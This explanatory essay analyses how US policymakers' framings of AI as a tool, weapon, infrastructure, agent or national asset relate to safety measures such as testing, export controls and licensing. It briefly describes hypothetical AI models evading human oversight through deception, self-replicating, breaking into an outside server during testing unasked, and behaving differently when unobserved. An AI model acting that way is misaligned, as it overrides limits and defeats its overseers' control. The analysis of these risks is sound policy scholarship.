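# How policymakers' mental models of AI as a national asset shape safety decisions

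## Four descriptions of AI and the safety decisions at stake

The people who write government strategies, budgets and laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of thing it is. Some legislators, executive officials and defence planners call it a tool, while others call it a weapon, infrastructure, or an agent that pursues goals. Many add that it belongs to the nation and that the nation must not lose it. The description could affect safety decisions because each one suggests a different source of harm. An official who thinks of AI as a tool will worry about it being used by the wrong person, while one who thinks of it as an agent will worry about the system itself. Does the description an official uses change which safety measures that official accepts?

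### Mental models and frames

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a thing is, what makes it go wrong and who can fix it. *Mental models* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2011), a review for natural resource managers, describes them as personal, internal representations of external reality that people build from experience, reason with and use to filter new information. A senator who pictures AI as ordinary software may treat a report of a misbehaving AI model as a bug report, while a colleague who pictures something more like a disobedient employee will be alarmed by it.

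A frame describes an issue in a way that stresses some features and so suggests certain causes and remedies. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists identified foreign civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the source, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side.

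Researchers can identify a frame in a text, but they can only infer an official's mental model from what that official says and chooses. Speechwriters, lawyers and other agencies work on a speech before anyone delivers it, and two people with opposite pictures of AI can sign the same strategy. A minister may talk of a race with China because the finance ministry responds to that argument. Interviews and surveys get closer to what a person thinks, but they also rely on what people say, which is why Jones and colleagues treat methods for eliciting mental models as a problem that still needs work.

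### Four frames and a claim about value

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and noted what each emphasises to policymakers. Four broad frames cover the official language that bears on safety. All four appear in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum about AI in national security that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026.

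The tool frame presents AI as an instrument whose effects depend on who uses it. The fact sheet applies this frame by making a benefit of AI conditional on appropriate use: "Used appropriately, it can help protect troops on the battlefield." Maas associates the tool analogy with questions of reliability and engineering.

In the weapon frame, AI is a capability for attack or deterrence and is most dangerous in an adversary's hands. The fact sheet promises "technological overmatch against every adversary", using the military term for decisive superiority. According to Maas, this frame draws attention to proliferation, the laws of war and the risk of terrorist attacks.

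The infrastructure frame treats AI and its chips, data centres and power supply as a single system that the country depends on and must build and protect. Under the June memorandum, the government is to drive "the buildout of next-generation, high-security computing facilities". Departments must also ensure that no outside body can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which American forces depend. Maas has no entry for infrastructure, and his nearest, the "generally enabling technology", is based on electricity and draws attention to economic effects more than to protection.

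The agent frame presents AI as a system that pursues goals and may act against the wishes of its makers and users. It appears only faintly in the fact sheet, which calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", words that could also describe an ordinary machine. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) went further in a one-page summary of an executive order from the same month, warning of models that can "carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input". This wording falls between the weapon frame and the agent frame because the system acts largely by itself, but the committee does not suggest that it acts against its operator.

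The word "agent" alone doesn't reliably show which frame a policymaker is using. In that executive order, number 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump directed prosecutors to pursue people who break into computer systems, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". This wording belongs to the tool frame because it treats the agents as something a person uses to commit a crime.

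To call AI a national asset is to describe it as a source of national power that the state should own, lead in, protect or deny to rivals. This describes AI's value to the state but leaves open what AI is and how it might go wrong, so it can accompany any of the four frames. A state may want to have the best tools, the strongest weapons or the largest data centres, and it may want to be the first to command a powerful agent. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, makes the national-asset claim directly, saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ..." and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

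Maas lists a "critical strategic asset" among his analogies, but he models it on nuclear weapons and so combines the idea that AI is valuable with the idea that it is like a weapon. Separating the two is useful because valuing AI is compatible with different policies. An official could guard it more closely or remove obstacles to its development. Trump did both in the June order, promising to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

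### The measures on offer

Safety policy for AI draws on a fairly stable set of measures:

- Rules for users forbid or punish particular uses of AI, such as fraud or breaking into computers.
- Testing before release lets a government or an outside evaluator look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer or operator to tell an authority when a system has failed or done harm.
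- Liability makes a company pay for damage that its system causes.
- Export controls keep chips, models or know-how from rival states.
- Secrecy confines sensitive knowledge to a cleared circle. It can cover test results or a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy.
- Protection of critical infrastructure hardens hospitals, banks, utilities and government networks against attack.
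- Human authorisation of force requires a person to approve the use of a weapon.
- Licensing forbids anyone to build or release certain models without a permit.
- A pause stops training or release for a set time, or until developers meet a condition.
- A ban outlaws a kind of system or a kind of use altogether.

Two equally strict measures can affect different people. An AI developer can usually welcome the prosecution of hackers, or better defences for rural hospitals, without changing its own plans. But licensing, pauses and bans stop the developer from deciding for itself whether to build or release a system.

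Testing can also be weak or strong, so it isn't enough to know that officials accept it. Trump's June order asked agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A crude tally would count both someone who supported only the signed version and someone who wanted three months of compulsory testing as supporters of testing.

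How an AI system is classified can determine how a measure applies to it. Maas gives the example of liability for what chatbots write. A chatbot's maker might get some of the legal protection that online services have for other people's content if American courts liken the chatbot to a search engine, but could be liable for its output if they treat it as a content provider in its own right.

### Who decides in the United States

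Congress passes federal statutes and controls spending. A compulsory licence, a nationwide liability rule or a general ban would ordinarily need its vote. Its committees also hold hearings, where members describe AI in public without having to decide anything.

The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, within existing law and budgets, and can make voluntary agreements with companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI firms signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'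 led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence leads the group, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of AI policy, Trump has already treated AI as partly a security matter, however the group goes on to describe it.

Federal departments do much of the practical work. The Commerce Department manages voluntary reviews of new models. People familiar with the reviews told Curi (*Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026) that they have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce also houses a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the arrangement has raised concern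 about the centre's independence. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models".

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, is a large customer of the AI industry and decides which systems it buys and on what terms. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. It also writes the military's rules on autonomous weapons, and the June memorandum requires the Secretary of War to issue an updated directive on them.

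States can pass their own AI laws, and their attorneys general can sue. Under federal preemption, however, a federal law or policy can override or block state laws on the same matter. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) reads the June order as building on a December 2025 executive order about preempting state AI laws. A dispute over preemption can therefore decide whether a safety measure takes effect, even when nobody in the dispute argues about the measure itself.

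### Four questions for every piece of evidence

Strategy papers, hearings, surveys, experiments, crisis exercises and decisions are very different kinds of evidence. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What does the official say AI is?
2. Where does the official say harm comes from?
3. Which measure does the official accept?
4. Which measure does the official refuse?

They adapt Entman's account of framing as defining a problem, diagnosing its causes, judging those responsible and suggesting remedies. The fourth question comes from his remark that what a frame omits can guide an audience as much as what it includes.

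The June order shows how the answers look. Trump describes advanced AI there as something that makes the nation stronger and also raises new security concerns. Harm comes from adversaries who steal technology, from criminals who use AI, and from weak points in American computer systems. Nowhere does the text mention a model that acts against its own developer. The measures Trump accepts are voluntary early access, classified tests of cyber abilities, a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and prosecutions. He refuses one measure by name, stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. (Congress could still create one.)

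The order does not mention incident reporting, liability, export controls, pauses or bans. Other laws or agencies may cover these, so omissions need their own entry, separate from refusals. An omission can still be significant. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, with war probably to follow. They tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so hardly anyone had to explain what was wrong with it.

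### Why a match between words and measures proves little

Officials may choose a policy first and then adopt the description of AI that supports it. So even if officials who use the weapon frame turn out to favour export controls, and those who use the agent frame favour pauses, that would not show that the frames shaped their choices. Maas writes that when the American military framed the internet as "cyberspace", one more domain of conflict beside land, sea, air and space, the framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's argument in The Regulatory Review, says instead that the rhetoric "helped justify" the military's involvement. That wording leaves open the possibility that the military already wanted the role and chose the term to make it sound natural, as any institution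 seeking a mission has reason to do.

Interests can also shape both what policymakers say and what they decide. Trump postponed signing the June order, and The Washington Times (2026) quoted his worry that it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. He signed it less than two weeks later, and participation by developers was voluntary, as Newsday (2026) reported. His stated reason seems to fit the race argument, the claim that a government should reject or weaken a safety measure because a rival state would otherwise gain the lead. A month of government access also suits the companies better than the 90 days in the earlier draft, so this episode alone does not show how much the race argument or the industry's interest influenced the decision.

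The national-asset claim in particular is also hard to use as an explanation for decisions. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of Trump's task force, told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. But Curi also found the administration split over oversight. Kupor had an obvious reason to present a united front, but if he was even roughly right, the shared claim did not settle what to do. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had privately encouraged some oversight, while the investor David Sacks and the Pentagon official Emil Michael were wary of new rules and anything that might slow development.

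Even a frame that its author chose sincerely may not influence readers. Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee an effect on the audience, because people notice and remember what fits the ideas they already hold. To show that a description changed a decision, a researcher needs cases in which the description changed but the interests did not, or an experiment that assigns descriptions at random.

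## How a description could change a decision

Getting from "AI is a weapon" to "this company must not publish its model" may take several steps of reasoning. Theories of metaphor, security and law each explain some of those steps, but they differ on how much the description itself contributes to the decision.

### Reasoning by metaphor

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people think about abstract things in terms of concrete ones. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, explains this as a mapping from a concrete source domain that people already know to an abstract target domain that they want to understand. When people talk about argument as war, war is the source and argument is the target. They also carry over inferences from the source, which Lakoff and Johnson call entailments. A claim becomes something to defend, an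 objection becomes an attack, and somebody has to lose. People can then easily overlook that two people who argue may be trying to work something out together.

Talking about AI as a race could have a similar effect. A race has a finish line and a winner, so officials may focus on speed and the rival's position, and see a three-month safety test as three months without progress. Stone warns that policymakers may neglect long-term consequences because these lie beyond the finish line. He also sees some good in the metaphor, since races have rules and the comparison could encourage competitors to follow them.

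To make such metaphors easier to compare, Stone sorted the 685 entries in MetaNet, a database of metaphors, into groups by hand and checked the groups against 82 studies of political language. This produced 49 "narrative frames", made up of 22 main frames and 27 variants. Race, for instance, is a variant of journey, and it combines with war to make "arms race". The sorting required judgement, as when Stone put "the future of a nation is the path of a boat" under journeys, though he could have put it under machines. He used only English-language studies and has not yet assessed whether a second coder would reach the same groups.

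A researcher could misuse this typology by counting war metaphors to measure the weapon frame. Stone lists "on the front lines of AI ethics" as an example of the war frame, but someone who says this is picturing the policy debate as a battle and may not think of AI as a weapon.

Maas divides the 55 analogies he collected for AI itself into five groups, according to whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. He files "agent" under how AI works, "tool" under how people relate to it and "weapon" under what it is for. These descriptions answer different questions, so an official can hold all three without contradiction. For example, an air force might regard a system that works as an agent as a mere tool and use it as a weapon.

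Maas also lists five stages at which an analogy can have an effect, and lawmaking is only the last of them:

- **Innovation.** Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with", and their research moved away from human-like thinking machines.
- **Research on impacts.** A definition affects which academic disciplines take up a technology and which risks they look for.
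- **The political agenda.** The definition of AI affects which measurements analysts use to compare countries, and therefore which country appears to be ahead.
- **Policymaking.** Officials who call AI a product tend to reach for product-safety rules, which can miss risks that arise during development.
- **Legislation and court rulings.** Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, with very different results for their legality.

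An analogy can therefore influence a decision years before an official faces it, by shaping which experts and measurements are available when the official decides. A study of the official's speeches would miss this influence. The effect may be small. In an experiment that Maas cites, describing crime as a "virus" rather than a "beast" made people favour public-health measures more, but most still preferred law and order.

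### AI as a security matter

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, explains how an ordinary policy issue becomes an emergency. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises its central claim that an issue becomes a security matter when people succeed in presenting it as an existential threat that requires extraordinary measures. The process starts with a "securitising move", in which a political actor names a threat, names the thing under threat (the "referent object", such as the nation) and argues that normal procedures are too slow. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that the move fails unless an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts it. The same paper suggests that abstract threats meet less resistance because few people have direct experience that contradicts them. If so, a government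 would find it easier to securitise a future superintelligence than the chatbots its voters use at work.

If an official sees AI as a national asset, the referent object (the thing under threat) is American leadership in AI, and the extraordinary measure might be a crash building programme or a waiver of environmental rules. An official who sees AI as an agent that could escape control would treat AI as the threat, and the extraordinary measure might be a ban. Both would be securitising AI, so knowing that an official treats AI as a matter of national survival is not enough to predict whether that official wants more safety rules or fewer.

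Guo and Zhang make a related criticism, that the theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but does little to explain what governments then do. They turn to institutional logics, the settled habits and rules of each system of government, to explain those responses. In their study of policy texts, the word "safety" tended to appear near "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. These word patterns do not show which measures any official would accept, but they point to institutional habit as a third possible explanation, besides frames and interests. For example, an export-control office may propose export controls because that is what it knows how to do.

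### Which harms the law covers

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), the legal scholar Claire Boine argues that the stories policymakers tell about AI determine what the law covers. Her main example is the European Union's AI Act.

When the European Commission began work on the 2020 white paper that laid the foundations for the Act, the best-known cases of harm from AI were scandals about automated decisions. Amazon had developed a recruiting tool that penalised résumés containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm had wrongly flagged thousands of families as benefit cheats. With such cases in mind, officials drafted a product-safety law that put heavier duties on AI in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement.

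In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did not fit the draft's categories. Legislators had little evidence about the harms of general-purpose systems and little time to gather it. They took advice from AI safety researchers, many of whom believed that a model's abilities, and so its risks, grow with the computing power used to train it. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

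According to Boine, companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, may escape both parts of the law. Their makers often use fairly small models, far below the threshold, and companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses. She cites the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed a romantic relationship with one of these chatbots.

The pictures of AI may not have caused the gap. In 2020 the Commission had much better evidence about recruiting software than about chatbots that hardly anyone had used. Officials who had no particular picture of AI and followed the available evidence might have written much the same list.

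### What each frame implies

These theories support some predictions about an official who relied on a single frame. The table combines the four frames with the safety measures governments commonly consider.

| Frame | Supposed source of harm | Responsible party | Natural remedy | Remedy that looks pointless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A careless or malicious user, or a defect | The user, or the maker of a faulty product | Rules for users, prosecution, liability for defects | A pause, since it punishes everyone for what a few users do |
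| Weapon | An adversary who obtains it or builds a better one | The hostile state or group, and anyone who let the technology leak | Export controls, secrecy, deterrence | A ban at home, since it would not bind the adversary |
| Infrastructure | Breakdown, sabotage or dependence on a foreign supplier | The operator and the state | Protection of networks, spare capacity, incident reporting | A shutdown, since it causes the very loss of service that people fear |
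| Agent | The system's own behaviour | The developer who built and released it | Testing, licensing, a pause until control improves | Prosecution of users, since no user need have intended the harm |

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. The model could help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. The company wants to release it next month.

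An official with the tool frame would focus on the customers, and would want the company to check their identities and keep records, and the police to prosecute anyone who uses the model to break into computers. One with the weapon frame would want to keep the model from the public, guard its weights and let the intelligence agencies use it before a rival builds one. An official with the infrastructure frame would worry most about the flaws the model can find, and would want the company to give hospitals, banks and utilities early access and delay the general release until they have made repairs. One with the agent frame would worry that a system that can break into computers is itself running on one, and would oppose release until the company could show that the model stays inside its test environment.

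All four officials might vote for testing before release, but they would want different tests. The first would test whether the model refuses criminals' requests, the second how powerful its attacks are, the third which public services it could disable, and the fourth whether it obeys instructions when nobody appears to be watching. Their disagreement would become obvious if the model broke into an outside server during testing without being asked. The first official would consider this a defect for the company to fix before release, while the fourth would consider it a reason to stop.

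More specific analogies can also affect the release decision. Maas describes a debate in which some people compare AI research to open science, where researchers should share their findings whatever the risks, and others compare it to cybersecurity, where disclosure helps defenders. He warns that the cybersecurity comparison can mislead because society may not be able to "patch" the weaknesses that AI exploits. The comparison fits the flaw-finding model better than most, since software owners can issue patches, but a hospital that takes six months to install them would remain vulnerable during that time.

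### The race argument

The race argument is that a safety measure would give a rival the lead. It does not depend on what AI is, so officials can combine it with any of the frames. Even someone who sees AI as a dangerous agent can reason that it will be built anyway and that it would be better for a careful country to build it. The race argument can therefore lead officials to reject a safety measure that they would support based on their frame alone.

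Boine traces the American version of the argument to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind that beat two of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, the second of them in China. Two months after the second match, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the AlphaGo victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme, and American writers were soon describing an AI cold war. Boine argues that this story made export controls seem natural and shared safety rules seem naive. Her evidence is mostly the order of events, which is suggestive at best. As she notes, many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, and China's plan did not mention the United States.

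In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the deregulatory form of the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk reduction from near-term oversight, so a state should win first and regulate later. Abiri argues that the belief depends on three doubtful assumptions.

One assumption is that a lead in AI will last. Against this, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. But the figures are nearly two years old, and users' preferences are a poor guide to which model would be better at breaking into a military network.

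Another is that regulation slows development enough to matter. Abiri answers that good rules can save time, as when a British financial regulator's supervised trials of new products cut the average wait for authorisation by 40%. He adds that China regulates AI too. Baidu had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for roughly six months while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment. This example shows that Chinese companies do face rules, but it also supports the claim Abiri is disputing, because it shows that a compulsory review can delay a developer by half a year.

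The last assumption is that arriving first makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects a race without safeguards to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, wider access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody controls.

Still, relative capability does matter to security. Abiri himself presents the case for this, citing the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that peace is more likely when one side is much more powerful, because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, develops the point for AI. It argues that states try to preserve their relative power because they have no higher authority to protect them. A state that alone possessed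 superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

If they are right, even a lead of a few months could be decisive. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. The disagreement is about what a country could do with a short lead and how much of that lead a particular safety measure would use up. A 30-day test would use up far less than an indefinite pause, but politicians who use the race argument against "regulation" in general skip this calculation.

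### Who benefits from the race argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes in *US-China AI Race* (2023) how lobbyists came to present AI systems and the companies that build them as "strategic national assets", and how this helped the companies resist antitrust and privacy laws. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 an industry association argued that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

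The tactic did not always work. In an executive order that July, President Joe Biden rejected its logic and declared that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home. AI Now's examples also concern competition and privacy more than the safety of advanced models.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), two of the institute's researchers, have since extended the criticism to military AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race to loosen risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody must act. They point out that American engineers worked out formal risk limits for nuclear power during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union.

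Khlaaf and Myers West also deny that AI is itself a weapon, calling it a decision-support or automation function. This is close to the tool frame, yet they demand that military AI meet the same strict standards as other safety-critical equipment. The tool frame can therefore lead to engineering rules like those governments apply to aircraft, not only to light regulation.

### Electricity or the atom bomb

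The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known scholarly case for something like the tool frame in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly. They think people can keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They favour resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb harm from any source. They are wary of nonproliferation, or restricting who may have capable models, partly because it would concentrate power in a few companies.

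Hendrycks and colleagues reject the comparison with electricity because they think it understates the danger. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology instead, and most of their remedies come from that comparison. They argue that governments should track AI chips as they track fissile material, and protect model weights as they protect other dangerous secrets. They also want AI companies to block malicious users, much as DNA-synthesis firms refuse orders for known pathogens.

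*Superintelligence Strategy* derives Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. Besides treating AI as a weapon, the paper lists loss of control as a threat to national security and argues that one state's loss of control would endanger all the others. That gives rivals a reason to interfere even with a project that has no hostile purpose.

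Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence a promising alternative to racing but see serious problems with it. Deterrence could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening a missile strike, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. This is a problem for *Superintelligence Strategy*, because the security measures that keep terrorists from stealing a model could also make it harder for a rival state to disable one.

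The comparisons of AI to uranium and electricity are each only partly accurate. Advanced chips, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium. AI can also write software, which electricity cannot. An official who accepts either comparison in full will adopt policies designed for features that AI may not have.

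### Frames as justification

The rival hypothesis is that frames merely justify decisions that party or interest already dictates. Companies have plenty of reason to promote such frames. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". His company had obtained a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Wang may well have believed what he wrote, and the officials who repeat such language may believe it too, but the hypothesis still holds if they would have reached the same decision without it.

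Describing AI as a race with China can hardly determine which policies a government chooses, because two administrations have used that description to justify very different ones. According to Transformer, Biden's officials used it to justify restricting chip exports, while Trump's, after taking office in 2025, used it to justify removing regulations and spreading American technology as widely as possible.

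But neither administration saw AI only as a race. Some of Biden's advisers believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most tasks, might arrive soon and give its owner a lasting advantage. That belief makes denying chips to China look sensible. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. That definition is close to the infrastructure frame and makes exports look sensible. On this reading, the change in mental models led to the change in policy.

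Unfortunately, the interests changed as well. Anthropic favoured strict chip controls and Nvidia opposed them, and each company's views were closer to those of a different administration. Transformer also has an interest in the matter. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's thinking.

Historians have faced the same problem with decisions about war. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) examines whether American leaders used comparisons with Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu to decide on intervention in Vietnam or only to defend the decision. Drawing on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, Khong concluded that the analogies influenced the officials' reasoning. Private records make such a conclusion possible. If officials invoke China in public but discuss only contracts and donors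 in private, the race argument is probably a justification. They are more likely to mean it if they also worry about China in private and reject options because of it.

Without such records, the most useful cases are those in which a politician's description of AI favours one decision and their interests favour another. If the description matters, a senator who calls AI a weapon should oppose selling advanced chips to a rival country even when the manufacturer is a large employer in the senator's state. There would also be evidence for this if a senator came to see AI as an agent after an incident and then supported a licence that party leaders opposed. The rival hypothesis would gain support if a politician reversed position on testing when their party did and only afterwards began to describe AI differently.

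Both hypotheses can also be true of the same decision. Presidents tend to appoint people who already agree with them. Sacks could have sincerely held his view of AI and acted on it, and Trump could still have chosen him because that view suited the administration's supporters. To judge how much the view mattered, a historian would have to know what would have happened to Sacks if he had changed his mind.

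## Civilian strategy documents in the United States

Joe Biden set out federal policy on civilian AI in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes to the federal code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which commissioned a replacement, and in July his advisers delivered the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

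That November, Trump started a government science programme with another executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). In March 2026, his administration released its proposals for legislation, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Executive orders bind federal agencies, while the Action Plan only recommends steps to them. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, explain in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the March framework is not binding.

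| Document | Words that show the frame | Where harm comes from | Safety measures added or kept | Measures removed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | "both promise and peril" | Irresponsible use; models that help make weapons, hack or evade control | Compulsory reports from developers; testing guidelines | None |
| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" | Earlier rules that hold companies back | None | Policies from the 2023 order that conflict with the new aim |
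| Action Plan (July 2025) | "Build, Baby, Build!" | Red tape; theft and misuse; foreign technology; unpredictable models | Research on control; evaluations; secure data centres; incident response | Federal rules that hinder AI; some funding for states with burdensome laws |
| Genesis Mission order (November 2025) | "AI-accelerated innovation and discovery" | Slow scientific progress | A secure platform for research | None |
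| National Policy Framework (March 2026) | "Ensuring American AI Dominance" | Scams; harm to children; conflicting state laws | Protection of children; expertise in the security agencies | "Cumbersome" state laws; open-ended liability |

### Biden's reporting duty

Most of Biden's order belongs to the tool frame. He warned that "irresponsible use" could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, and he wrote that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it. But he also set special rules for "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. His examples were models that help amateurs make biological or nuclear weapons, automate hacking, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last example comes close to the agent frame. It could refer to a person using a model to escape oversight,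 but Biden also asked companies for test results on self-replication, which a model would have to do itself.

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require AI developers to report to the government. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack or provoke a model to find its flaws. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

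This was a duty to inform. A developer whose tests went badly had to tell the government, but could still release the model.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies for national defence. Biden argued that the country needed a continuous supply of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", so the government had to know what developers were making. Here, treating AI as a national asset supported more oversight of American companies.

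### Dominance as the aim

Trump's Executive Order 14179 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Biden had also wanted the United States to lead, but his order treated building safeguards and promoting them abroad, even among "our competitors", as part of leadership. Both presidents saw AI as a source of national strength but disagreed about whether safeguards add to that strength or reduce it.

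Trump's order added no safety measure. It told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order and to have inconsistent policies suspended or revised where necessary, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Trump had already removed the basis for the reporting duty by revoking Biden's order.

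Six months later, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, signed the introduction to the Action Plan, which compares the AI race to the space race. The plan declares AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and many of its recommendations follow from that. It recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also recommends that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, review the investigations it began under Biden to make sure that none advances a theory of liability that unduly burdens innovation.

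The Action Plan also acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan still treats AI as a tool, though an unreliable one, and presents this unpredictability as an obstacle to using it in defence and other work where lives are at stake. An official who frames AI as an agent might instead see a reason to delay a release. The plan proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, as well as a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses.

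Other measures survived too. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which reproduces most of the plan's text, proposes a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share warnings about AI threats, and incident-response teams that know how to deal with failing AI systems. The plan also has chapters on biosecurity, enforcing export controls for AI chips, and evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

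Most of these measures place little burden on American AI developers. A company can welcome government research on control and still release its models whenever it likes. Policymakers serving the industry's interests would therefore choose much the same measures as policymakers who saw AI as a national asset. Export controls are harder to explain by industry interests because they reduce Nvidia's sales, although they suit Anthropic.

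### Permits, power, chips and locks

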